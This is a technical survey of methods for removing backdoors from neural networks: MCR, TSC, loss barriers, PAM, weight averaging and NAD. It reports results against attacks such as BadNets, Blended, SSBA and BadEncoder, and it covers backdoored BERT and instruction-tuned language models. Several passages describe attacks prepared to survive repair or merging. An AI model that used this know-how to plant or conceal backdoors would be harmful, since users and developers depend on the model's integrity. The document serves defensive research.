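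The first path removes the most of the backdoor. The network at its middle works badly at first, like the average of the two toy networks, so training on clean images has to move the bend far, as it does between separately trained models. In the landscape plots for the SSBA model, the triggered loss rose steeply along this path. The clean loss also rose, because 5% of the data is too little to rebuild a classifier well.

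The second path recovers some of the lost accuracy but also brings back some of the backdoor. Realignment returns the damaged model to the basin of the current one, where mixing the two sets of weights works reasonably well. At t = 0.4, the path's coefficients are 0.36 for the current model, 0.48 for the bend and 0.16 for the realigned model, so in the first round the backdoored weights still contribute 36% directly. TSC therefore needs several rounds. For the SSBA model, one round was not enough, and the ASR along the second path fell with each repetition.

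TSC trains six paths for 200 passes each, or 1,200 passes through the clean set. When that set is 5% of the training data, this equals 60 passes through the full training set, compared with the 100 that Peng and colleagues used to train their original CIFAR-10 models. In the same comparison, MCR trained only one path for 200 passes, so part of TSC's advantage could come from longer training. The first round is a fairer comparison because each method has trained one path. As t approached 0.5, the ASR fell faster on TSC's first path than on MCR's, which suggests that the distant endpoint helps, but clean accuracy also fell faster.

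### What the theorem proves

Peng and colleagues say they prove that TSC raises the loss on poisoned samples. What they prove is weaker.

The theorem compares two paths that start from the same model A, one leading to B and the other to C. It makes four assumptions:

- The activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a limited change in their input causes a limited change in their output.
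- All three models already perform nearly optimally.
- In every layer, the activations of B are at least as close to those of A as the activations of C are.
- The weights of B and C have the same overall size in each layer, and so do the two bends, each measured from the midpoint of its endpoints.

The conclusion is that there are upper bounds on the average loss along the two paths, U_AB and U_AC, with U_AB ≤ U_AC.

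The proof follows the activations through the network. The path can be written as (1 − t)A + tB + 2t(1 − t)θ̃, where θ̃ is the bend's distance and direction from the midpoint. In the first layer, for an input x, the activations at position t differ from those of A by at most

t · d₁(A, B) + 2t(1 − t) · ‖W̃₁‖ · ‖x‖,

where d₁(A, B) is the distance between the first-layer activations of A and B, and W̃₁ is the first layer of θ̃. Later layers can stretch this difference only by limited factors, so a similar bound holds at the output and then for the loss. Each step grows with the distance between the endpoints. A more distant endpoint therefore gives a higher bound. Since alignment minimises that distance and misalignment maximises it, the bound is lowest for an aligned copy, higher for a copy left in its original order and highest for a misaligned one.

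But a higher upper bound doesn't mean a higher loss. If the bounds for two paths are 2 and 5, the actual losses could be 1.5 on the first path and 0.1 on the second. Showing that TSC removes a backdoor would require a lower bound on the triggered loss, which the theorem doesn't provide.

The argument applies to any dataset, not just triggered images, so misalignment raises the bound for clean images too. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they add the second stage. The theorem's ordering of the bounds holds for the data on which the activation distances were measured, but the defender can measure them only on clean images. A reordering that maximises the distance on clean images may not maximise it on triggered ones. The condition on the bends is also questionable, because each bend comes from its own training run and nothing forces two of them to be equally large.

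The theorem makes it plausible that the loss can rise more along the path when an endpoint is misaligned. Experiments are needed to determine whether the loss on triggered inputs does rise while the loss on clean inputs stays low.

### What TSC removes and what it costs

Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR. The poisoning rate was 5% for the CIFAR-10 models and 1% for the ImageNet100 models, which are 50-layer residual networks.

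| Dataset and attack | Before repair | MCR | TSC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 92.6% / 88.7% | 92.2% / 7.6% | 89.2% / 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 93.7% / 99.6% | 93.2% / 99.0% | 90.1% / 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA | 93.3% / 94.9% | 92.9% / 92.1% | 89.4% / 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 91.5% / 90.2% | 92.9% / 95.5% | 90.4% / 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 93.3% / 98.3% | 92.9% / 99.9% | 90.0% / 2.4% |
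| CIFAR-10, SIG | 93.3% / 95.1% | 93.0% / 95.8% | 90.4% / 2.2% |
| ImageNet100, BadNets | 84.6% / 99.9% | 85.1% / 99.9% | 78.1% / 0.1% |
| ImageNet100, Blended | 84.9% / 98.0% | 85.0% / 97.6% | 75.9% / 6.4% |
| ImageNet100, SSBA | 84.0% / 99.4% | 85.1% / 97.7% | 79.9% / 4.9% |

TSC removed far more of the backdoor than MCR in every row. It also worked on the VGG and Inception-v3 networks, where its worst result was 9.1%, and against newer attacks built to be hard to remove. One of these, SBL, trains the backdoor to withstand later fine-tuning. With BadNets as the base attack, the SBL backdoor still worked on 92% of triggered CIFAR-10 images after MCR, compared with 1.1% after TSC.

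Peng and colleagues count a repair as successful when the ASR is below 15%, and TSC met that standard in all their tests with ordinary classifiers. The standard is generous, since the repaired Blended model still classified roughly one in ten triggered images as the target class. The rate was 14.5% after repair against the Narcissus attack, which optimises a trigger for correctly labelled images. Peng and colleagues also don't report accuracy on triggered images.

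Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points for the CIFAR-10 models in the table. For Blended, it fell from 93.66% to 90.14%. ImageNet100 models lost more, up to 9 points. A defender who doesn't know whether her model has a backdoor may lose accuracy for no benefit, since untampered models lost 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet100.

A simpler method sometimes did as well with fewer resources. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that searches for flat regions of the loss landscape, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the SSBA backdoor on CIFAR-10 to 2.9% and kept clean accuracy at 92.7%. It was less effective against Blended, leaving an ASR of 30%.

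Moving the path position t towards 0.5 or adding rounds removes more of the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy. Peng and colleagues chose t = 0.4 and three rounds by averaging results over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, using triggers that a real defender wouldn't have. The same settings also worked on ImageNet100 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, so they are less likely to suit only CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, one or two rounds were enough for some attacks, but at 1% some backdoors needed all three.

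### Models trained without labels

Many image models now start from an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of features. A small model trained on those features then does the classification. Encoders often learn from images without class labels, so repairs that depend on labels don't apply directly to them. MCR and TSC can both be applied to encoders because training a path requires only some training loss. The defender trains the path with the same method that produced the encoder.

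One such method, SimCLR, trains an encoder to give similar features to two distorted versions of the same picture. Peng and colleagues tested encoders altered by the BadEncoder attack, which gives triggered images features like those of the target class. They applied two rounds of TSC with t = 0.25, then trained a linear classifier on the repaired encoders' features to measure accuracy and ASR.

Here MCR compared much better with TSC. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to STL10, another set of everyday photographs, MCR lowered the ASR from 99.7% to 7.9% with an accuracy of 74.9%, while TSC lowered it to 4.4% with an accuracy of 71.1%. On traffic signs, both methods brought the ASR below 2%. MCR failed only on the house numbers of SVHN, where the ASR remained at 65.6%, compared with 10.3% for TSC. Results were similar for an encoder trained on the larger ImageNet collection. MCR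 removed the backdoor for STL10 and traffic signs, with a smaller loss of accuracy than TSC, but left an ASR of 34% on SVHN.

The gap between MCR and TSC was wider for CLIP. CLIP learns from 400 million captioned images and can then classify pictures without further training by comparing them with written labels, which is called zero-shot classification. Its training data isn't public, so the defender used MS-COCO, about 120,000 captioned photographs, as the clean set. MCR left the ASR above 96% on every task, while TSC brought it below 6%, and mostly below 2%.

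TSC can lower accuracy sharply when the clean set differs from the original data. After TSC, zero-shot accuracy fell from 70% to 42% on CIFAR-10 and from 30% to 17% on traffic signs. On Pascal VOC, whose photographs resemble those in MS-COCO, it rose from 71% to 75%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the encoder forgot features it didn't need for MS-COCO. The same forgetting may partly explain why the backdoor was removed, since triggers are also missing from MS-COCO.

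### An attacker who prepares for the reordering

Peng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about TSC. He misaligns a copy of his backdoored model, as the defender would, then trains a backdoored path between the two models, much as the attacker did in Zhao and colleagues' final test. He then releases one endpoint of the path.

They converted eight attacks in this way. TSC left an ASR between 1.6% and 7.3% on CIFAR-10, and between 0.2% and 9.6% on ImageNet100. Oddly, the prepared Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 was easier to remove than the ordinary one, with an ASR of 7.3% instead of 10.5%, so it is a weak test of TSC.

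In the landscape plots for a prepared BadNets model, triggered loss was low along the attacker's own path, as he intended. His preparation still failed, because the defender's path started from the same released model but went through a different region, where triggered loss was high. Peng and colleagues give two reasons why the paths differed. The defender trains only on clean images, so nothing in her training steers her path toward his. Many different reorderings can also satisfy the misalignment objective, so her second endpoint needn't be the one he prepared for.

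## Straight lines between backdoored, clean and repaired models

A curved path between two models depends on the data and the training run that shaped it. The straight line between them does not. It consists of the weights

w(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + t·w₂, with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1,

and anyone who has both models can compute every point on it without training. Researchers use such lines to measure how closely two models resemble each other, for example a backdoored model and its repaired version. Defenders can also use them for repair, since averaging the weights of two models means choosing a point on the line between them.

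### Barriers on clean and triggered inputs

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call two well-trained models connected along a path if the loss never rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. A loss barrier is a rise above that average. Its height on a dataset D is

B_D = max_t { L_D(w(t)) − [(1 − t)·L_D(w₁) + t·L_D(w₂)] }.

Suppose two CIFAR-10 networks each have a loss of 0.2, and the network halfway between them gives all ten classes the same probability. That middle network's cross-entropy loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, so the barrier is at least 2.1.

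The result depends on which inputs D contains. On clean inputs, the backdoored model and the clean model both have low loss, so a barrier appears as a hump between two low points. On triggered inputs scored against the attacker's label, only the backdoored model has low loss, so the loss must rise somewhere along the line from it to the clean model. If the loss rises near the backdoored model, the trigger works only in models nearly identical to that one, but if it rises near the clean model, a small step towards the backdoored weights restores the backdoor. Plotting the curve for triggered inputs requires knowing the trigger.

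### What a barrier can and can't prove

A barrier on clean inputs doesn't prove that two models behave differently, because a barrier can also appear between a network and a copy of it with reordered neurons. Lubana and colleagues therefore also measure the barrier along the line after reordering one model's neurons to match the other's.

A flat line also doesn't prove that two models behave alike. Suppose that an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and that both equal the correct answer in every training example. A model that outputs x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ both have zero loss, as does every mixture (1 − t)x₁ + t·x₂. But someone who can change x₂ can completely control the second model's output without affecting the first model's.

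The same thing happens with real backdoors. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, fine-tuned one copy of CLIP's image encoder on clean data and another on poisoned data. They then added a growing multiple of the difference to the clean weights:

w_clean + λ(w_backdoored − w_clean).

Values of λ between 0 and 1 give the points on the straight line between the two models. Along this line, accuracy on clean images stayed steady while the attack success rate rose sharply, so testing only on clean images would not distinguish the safe model from the backdoored one.

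### Tests with planted cues

Lubana and colleagues asked whether a barrier on the straight line between two models shows that they rely on different features of the input. They call two models mechanistically similar if they are insensitive to the same changes in the input. For example, a model that identifies cows by their shape can still recognise them against a new background, but one that relies on green fields can't. These two models are mechanistically dissimilar even if they score equally well on ordinary photographs.

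Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to training images to control which features a model used. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position indicated the class. Networks tend to learn simple features first, so those trained on these images relied on the box. The researchers then tested these networks on images with the correct box, no box, a box in a random position, and the correct box on a picture from another class.

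Such a cue resembles a trigger but isn't quite a backdoor, because it points to the correct class of each training image, while a trigger usually points to one wrong class.

The researchers found low-loss quadratic curves, of the kind used in MCR, between a ResNet-18 trained with the cue and another trained without it. They found no low-loss straight line, even after reordering the neurons. Earlier theorems imply that some low-loss path always joins two such models if the network is large enough. This is encouraging for path-based repair, which needs a path from a model that uses the trigger to one that doesn't.

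Based on these tests, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no low-loss straight line joins two models, even after reordering, the models must be mechanistically dissimilar. They show this holds for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and support it with experiments on larger networks. They explicitly don't claim the converse, which Pawlak and colleagues' result would contradict.

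Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to backdoor repair. They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on images with the cue, then fine-tuned them for 100 passes over images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, loss stayed low along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned models, and the fine-tuned model still relied on the cue. A large learning rate produced a loss barrier between the two models and stopped the fine-tuned model from relying on the cue, but steps that large also tend to damage useful features.

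When the cue had predicted the class perfectly during the original training, however, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and changed the model's behaviour. These networks had learned to ignore the pictures entirely, so fine-tuning had to teach them ordinary recognition almost from scratch. Something similar may explain why MCR succeeded against the SIG attack when every target-class image carried the signal.

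### Fine-tuning away from the original model

Lubana and colleagues turned the conjecture into a training method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). If a barrier indicates different mechanisms, then pushing the model to a place where a barrier separates it from the original should change what it relies on. The loss has three terms:

L = L_CE(θ; D_NC) + L_B + L_I / K.

Here θ is the model in training, D_NC is a small dataset without the cue, and K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second creates the barrier, using a dataset D_C that contains the cue:

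L_B = E_t | 1 − L_CE(w(t); D_C) |,

where w(t) is a random point on the line between θ and the original model. This term is smallest when the loss at such points equals 1. Without a fixed target, training could keep increasing the loss there indefinitely. The third term, L_I, compares the model's average internal features for each class with and without the cue, and penalises the squared distance between them. The barrier makes the model change its mechanism, and this last term selects a mechanism that ignores the cue.

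The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-18 models after fine-tuning on 2,500 images without the cue. The percentages in the first column are the shares of the original training images that had the cue. A model that ignores the cue should score about the same in the first three result columns and no better than chance in the last, which counts answers that match the box rather than the picture.

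| Training data and method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Other picture, correct cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 60%: fine-tuning | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 60%: CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 90%: fine-tuning | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 90%: CBFT | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 60%: fine-tuning | 44.4 | 99.2 | 12.8 | 85.3 |
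| CIFAR-100, 60%: CBFT | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 90%: fine-tuning | 25.2 | 79.2 | 9.8 | 57.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 90%: CBFT | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate left the first CIFAR-10 model almost entirely dependent on the box. CBFT removed that dependence and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. On CIFAR-100, with 90% of the training images carrying the cue, the CBFT model was right 73% of the time when the box was there and only 29% of the time when it wasn't. Lubana and colleagues describe the CBFT models as completely invariant to the cue, which is too strong for CIFAR-100.

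CBFT can't remove an unknown backdoor, because two of its terms need images that contain the cue. A defender who had such images could instead label them correctly and fine-tune on them.

### Repaired models that relearn the backdoor

Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept using the cue, so a test with the cue would have exposed them. A repaired model might pass a test with the trigger and still retain part of what it learned from the attacker. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for such traces in models repaired by five methods: ANP, which prunes neurons; I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST, which are variants of fine-tuning; and BTI, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to resist it. They did not examine MCR, TSC or NAD.

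After each repair, the researchers briefly trained the model on data that included a few triggered images with the attacker's label, and measured the ASR again. Any network could learn a backdoor from enough such images, so they gave the same training to a clean model as a control. They also tested an idealised repair, exact purification, in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with correct labels.

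Each cell below gives the ASR in per cent after the repair, then after the retest. The models are ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%. The last row is Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the repair that Min and colleagues proposed.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Clean-label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
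| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |
| PAM | 1.1 → 3.9 | 1.7 → 2.7 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 4.9 → 8.3 |

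Every repaired model had an ASR below 6% and would have passed an ordinary test. After the retest, models repaired by the five existing methods had ASRs between 55% and 100%, while the clean model stayed at about 8% or less. The return of a backdoor in a model that had passed a repair test is called reactivation. The contrast with the clean model is good evidence that the repairs had not fully removed the backdoor.

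Reactivation was less consistent in a larger network, ResNet-50. After I-BAU, the ASR returned to only 18% for BadNets and 24% for the clean-label attack, and after FT-SAM, to only 18% for the clean-label attack. It rose above 50% in every other combination of these five methods and four attacks.

A model that can relearn a backdoor quickly becomes dangerous only when something reactivates the backdoor. That could happen if a user adapts the model to new data that an attacker has also poisoned. Min and colleagues found that an attacker could sometimes reactivate the backdoor without changing the weights, by altering the triggered images further. This raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on a clean model. Alterations prepared against one repair method were less effective against the others, with an average ASR of 32%.

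### The line back to the backdoored model

To find out why exact purification held up so much better, Min and colleagues measured the ASR at points along a straight line from each backdoored model (t = 0) to its repaired version (t = 1). After exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until t fell below 0.2, where the backdoored weights make up more than 80% of the mixture. After the other repairs, the ASR had already recovered to more than 20% at points in the half of the line nearer the backdoored model where it was still no more than 2% after exact purification.

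The researchers conclude that ordinary repairs leave a model too close to the backdoored one, so a little further training can restore the backdoor. They also say the backdoored and repaired models lie in separate loss basins. On triggered inputs, however, this separation adds little to what the low ASR already showed, since a model that resists the trigger necessarily has a high loss against the attacker's label.

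The position at which the ASR climbs is more informative, but it gives only a relative distance. A point at t = 0.2 is one fifth of the way along the line, however long the line is, so two repaired models with identical curves could lie at very different distances from the backdoored weights.

The curves also show only an association. Exact purification may have removed the features that detect the trigger, which could explain both why it resisted the retest and why the ASR stayed low along the line. Testing whether moving further from the backdoored model helps would require training a model to do so.

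### Path-Aware Minimization

PAM does this by taking its training signal from a point slightly nearer the backdoored model. The defender first uses BTI to create synthetic triggered images, gives them their correct labels and adds them to the clean set. With w₀ for the backdoored weights and w for the current ones, she then minimises

E_{(x,y)} [ ℓ( f(w + ρ·d/‖d‖; x), y ) ], where d = w₀ − w.

The vector d points from the current model back to the backdoored one, and ρ sets the length of the step in that direction. Each round of training goes as follows.

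1. The defender takes a step of length ρ from the current model towards the backdoored one.
2. She computes the gradient of the loss there, on a batch of clean and synthetic triggered images.
3. She returns to the current model and applies that gradient to it.

For example, if the current model is 5 units away from the backdoored one and ρ = 0.5, PAM computes the gradient at a model one tenth of the way back. That model responds more strongly to the trigger, so it still makes mistakes on the synthetic images when the current model has nearly stopped making them. PAM therefore keeps changing the current model when ordinary fine-tuning would have little left to correct.

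BTI is a useful comparison because it trains on the same kind of synthetic images without the backward step. After the retest, its ASR was between 69% and 100%, while PAM's was at most 8.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two training procedures also differ in other ways. But Min and colleagues also varied ρ within PAM, and larger steps made the model much more resistant to retraining, with slightly lower clean accuracy. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than the curves alone.

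On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7% on average, and the ASR rose from 2.2% after repair to 4.6% after the retest. Results were weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%, and the ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5% in the retest, with a high of 14.3% for SSBA.

On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used ρ = 0.5 against Blended and SSBA but 0.9 against BadNets and the clean-label attack, although a real defender doesn't know which attack she faces. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%, and report that results change little once ρ exceeds 0.3. PAM also needs synthetic triggers that are reasonably close to the real one. BTI alone brought the ASR below 3% for all four attacks in the table, so these tests don't show how PAM would perform when trigger reconstruction fails.

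### Averaging weights as a repair

The simplest repair based on a straight line is to pick a point on it and stop. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, propose this for language models, where people often fine-tune the same public model for the same task and publish the results. The defender collects several such models and averages their weights with those of the suspect model w_p:

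w′ = (1/n)(w_p + w_1 + … + w_{n−1}).

If w̄ is the average of the other models, the merged model is (1/n)w_p + ((n − 1)/n)w̄, which is the point t = (n − 1)/n on the line from the suspect model w_p to w̄. With two models, t is 0.5, and with six it is about 0.83. The method needs no training and no clean set.

In their main tests, Arora and colleagues used BERT-base, an older language model of moderate size, as a text classifier. They poisoned 20% of the training examples in five ways. A text version of BadNets added rare words, and InsertSent added a fixed sentence. The Syntactic attack rephrased the text with an unusual grammatical structure, LWS replaced words with synonyms, and BITE added words to make them more common in examples with the target label.

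The table shows ASR as a percentage on SST-2, a collection of film reviews that the model labels positive or negative. The six-model merge combined all five backdoored models with one clean model.

| Attack | Before merging | Merged with one clean model | Merge of six models | Clean model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 100 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
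| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column is needed to interpret the others because, with only two possible labels, any mistake on a triggered review counts as a success for the attacker, and some of these attacks rewrite the text so heavily that even a clean model misclassifies it. The 47.5% for BITE is only about 6 points above the rate for a model without the backdoor.

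Merging a backdoored model with a single clean model left much of the backdoor in place. Merging the five backdoored models with each other, without a clean model, worked much better, with attack success rates (ASRs) from 4% to 49%. Each model had a different backdoor, so the other four behaved much like clean models on its trigger.

On three other datasets, merging six models reduced the average ASR from 97% to 51% for offensive tweets, from 91% to 2.8% for news topics, and from 99% to 27% for questions paired with possible answers. Clean models had ASRs of 42%, 2.1% and 15% on the same inputs. Some of the backdoor therefore seems to have survived in the question task, where InsertSent had an ASR of 29%, compared with 12% for a clean model. Clean accuracy changed by at most about 1 point on any dataset.

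The ASR after merging depended on the choice of partner models and on training length. When Arora and colleagues merged the SST-2 model carrying BadNets with a clean model trained on IMDB film reviews, the ASR stayed at 99.5%. Adding two more clean models, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, lowered it to 13.1%. A backdoored model trained for nine passes and merged with a clean model trained for three kept an ASR of 67%. Longer training probably moved the backdoored model further from the common starting point, which would give its changes more influence on the average.

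The method also worked on larger models. In an instruction-tuned language model that had learned to favour positive answers after a trigger phrase, merging with a clean model reduced the ASR from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model alone. In another model, which produced a fixed harmful text, the ASR fell from 98.5% to 2%. But a defender who knows that a comparable model is clean could use that one instead, and in the harmful-text test the clean model scored higher than the merged one on all four general benchmarks. Averaging is more useful when she has several models and can't tell which to trust.

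### Why a common starting model helps

Unlike networks trained from different random starting points, models fine-tuned from one pretrained model start with their neurons in the same order and usually stay fairly close together. Their internal features then change almost linearly along the line. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, give a bound on how far this can fail. If the models' weights differ by δ, and the curvature along the line is at most λ_max, then the features at position α differ from a weighted average of the two models' features by no more than

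½ · α(1 − α) · λ_max · ‖δ‖².

Doubling the distance between the models makes this bound four times as large. The bound is highest at the midpoint of the line, which is the average of the two models.

Near-linear features explain how averaging models can dilute a backdoor without harming ordinary accuracy. Suppose that on a triggered input, the real content adds 4 points to the true class's score and the trigger adds 10 to the target class's score. All the models respond to the content, so averaging leaves its 4 points unchanged. Only one model responds to the trigger, so averaging n models reduces the trigger's contribution to 10/n. With two models, the trigger adds 5 points and the averaged model still predicts the target class. With three, it adds 3.3 and the averaged model predicts the true class.

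*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar threshold in language models. A backdoor still worked in most cases after averaging two or three models, but averaging four removed most of it, and averaging six or more removed it completely. Pawlak and colleagues merged one CLIP encoder carrying BadNets with nine clean ones and measured an ASR of about 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy. *BadJudge* (2025) also credits dilution for the protection that merging gave to language models trained to grade other models' answers, even though both merged models were poisoned.

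### Backdoors that averaging keeps

Dilution works only if most of the models lack the backdoor in question. Write each fine-tuned model as w₀ + Δᵢ, where w₀ is the common starting model and Δᵢ is the change made by fine-tuning. The average is

(1/n) Σᵢ (w₀ + Δᵢ) = w₀ + (1/n) Σᵢ Δᵢ.

Averaging fine-tuned models shrinks each model's change Δᵢ but keeps the starting model w₀ at full weight. If the backdoor was already in w₀ and fine-tuning left it there, averaging any number of descendants will keep it. A backdoor can also survive if the models learned it separately from the same poisoned public dataset, because their changes then point in similar directions. Arora and colleagues' encouraging result with five backdoored models doesn't cover either case. MCR did remove backdoors that both endpoints shared, but it also trained on clean images.

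Attackers can also design backdoors to survive merging, and Pawlak and colleagues found that some remained effective even when nine of the ten merged models were clean.

Pawlak and colleagues tried to counter such attacks by moving along a line in the opposite direction. The defender plants a backdoor in a copy of the pretrained model, using a plain white square as the trigger. She then subtracts the resulting weight change from the merged model, hoping that the unknown backdoor relies on some of the same weights. This reduced the ASR from 84% to 67% on ImageNet100 and from 27% to 21% on CIFAR-100, while accuracy fell by less than half a point. The two backdoors do seem to overlap, but too little for a reliable repair.

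Zhu and colleagues instead train a new endpoint specifically to counteract the backdoor. If Δ_m is the merged model's change from the pretrained weights and Δ_a is the change in the new endpoint, the repaired model is

w₀ + (1 − α)Δ_m + αΔ_a.

The defender trains the endpoint on clean data while artificially changing the model's features to imitate a trigger's effect. The path here is a straight line from the model she wants to repair to this endpoint. As in MCR, she trains for low loss along the whole path, so that the repair depends less on finding the right position on it. Zhu and colleagues report that the backdoor stayed suppressed along the line, whether they fine-tuned all the weights or trained only a small set of added ones.

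## Fine-tuning a backdoored student under a teacher's attention maps

Li and colleagues introduced Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) in 2021. It adds a second training signal, from another model, to ordinary fine-tuning on the clean set. The method has two steps.

1. The defender copies the suspect model and fine-tunes the copy on the clean set. This copy is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from then on.
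2. She fine-tunes the original suspect model, the student, on the same images. The loss now also includes the distance between the student's attention maps and the teacher's.

The defender keeps the student and discards the teacher. The teacher is only a fine-tuned model, so it may still have much of the backdoor.

### What the attention maps record

A convolutional layer turns an image into a stack of C grids, called channels. Each channel holds the responses of one learned feature at every position in the image. An attention map collapses the stack into one grid by squaring the responses F_i(u) and adding them up at each position u:

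A(u) = Σ_{i=1}^{C} |F_i(u)|².

Li and colleagues found that in backdoored networks, the attention maps for a triggered image were brightest where the trigger was. These maps are unrelated to self-attention in transformers.

To compare two maps, the defender first divides each by its length as a vector, then measures the distance between the results. With A_T for the teacher's map and A_S for the student's, this is

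d = ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖₂ − A_S/‖A_S‖₂ ‖₂.

Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions. The student's activations are 3 and 1, and the teacher's are 1 and 2. Squaring gives (9, 1) and (1, 4), whose lengths are √82 ≈ 9.06 and √17 ≈ 4.12. The normalised maps are about (0.994, 0.110) and (0.243, 0.970), and the distance between them is √(0.751² + 0.860²) ≈ 1.14. The largest possible distance is √2 ≈ 1.41, which occurs when the two maps have no nonzero positions in common. Squaring gives more weight to the strongest responses, and without it the distance would be only 0.77.

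Normalisation removes the overall strength of the response, so doubling all the student's activations doesn't change its normalised attention maps. Summing over the channels removes any record of which ones responded. A copy of a network with reordered neurons, like the one TSC uses as an endpoint, therefore has the same attention maps as the original. The teacher and student can also have different numbers of channels.

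The full loss for the student is

L = E_{(x,y) ∼ D} [ CE(f_S(x), y) + β · Σ_{l=1}^{K} d_l(x) ].

Here D is the clean set, f_S is the student, d_l(x) is the distance at layer l for image x, and β sets the strength of the attention term. In residual networks, Li and colleagues compare maps after each of the K groups of layers.

Ordinary fine-tuning can't change a neuron that never responds to clean images. Li and colleagues argue that attention maps help with this, because a backdoor neuron can receive a gradient through the map even when clean images don't activate it. The gradient for a single activation is

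∂d/∂F_i(u) = 2F_i(u) · ∂d/∂A(u).

The second factor is the same for every channel at that position, so if the student's normalised map is too high there, the loss pushes down all the active channels, including any that belong to the backdoor. But the stronger claim is wrong, because the first factor is proportional to the channel's activation. A channel whose activation is exactly zero gets no gradient, and one at 0.1 gets a thirtieth of the gradient of one at 3. The attention term can therefore adjust backdoor neurons that respond weakly to clean images, but not those that don't respond at all.

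### The original results

Li and colleagues used WRN-16-1, a small 16-layer residual network, and gave the defender 5% of the training data. They trained the student for ten passes through this clean data. Two of the six attacks have not appeared earlier in this report. The Trojan attack derives its patch from the network's last layer, and Refool adds a reflection like one in a window pane. They tested Refool on German traffic signs and the other attacks on CIFAR-10. All values are percentages.

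| Attack | ASR before | Fine-tuning | MCR | NAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 100 | 17.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.8 | 41.3 | 19.6 |
| Blended | 100 | 36.6 | 64.3 | 4.0 |
| Clean-label | 99.2 | 75.1 | 33.0 | 9.2 |
| SIG | 99.9 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Refool | 95.2 | 14.4 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Mean ASR | 99.04 | 37.36 | 25.59 | 7.22 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 83.50 | 80.61 | 79.81 | 80.83 |

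NAD had the lowest mean ASR and lost slightly less clean accuracy than the other repairs. Its advantage was largest against Blended and the clean-label attack, where MCR and fine-tuning both left substantial backdoors. NAD was weakest against the Trojan attack, which still worked on one in five triggered images.

The amount of clean data made a large difference. With 1% of the training set (500 CIFAR-10 images), NAD left a mean ASR of 35.93% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.69 points. With 20%, NAD did about as well as MCR, while fine-tuning left an ASR about 10 points higher.

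Li and colleagues also tried to design a trigger that would be harder for NAD to remove. They moved the BadNets patch to the centre of the image, where the object usually is, so that it would shift the attention map less. For the strongest version of this trigger, fine-tuning left an ASR of 91% and NAD left 5.8%. In another test, the trigger made the model assign each image to the next class, and NAD reduced the ASR from 79% to 9.7%. Neither attacker trained the model to resist NAD, so these tests are milder than the prepared attacks against MCR and TSC.

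In a further comparison, the defender had the real trigger, as in Min and colleagues' exact purification. Against the clean-label attack, retraining on correctly labelled triggered images left an ASR of 25%, compared with 9% after NAD. Exact purification removed the same kind of backdoor almost completely from a larger network, so the retraining here may have been too weak.

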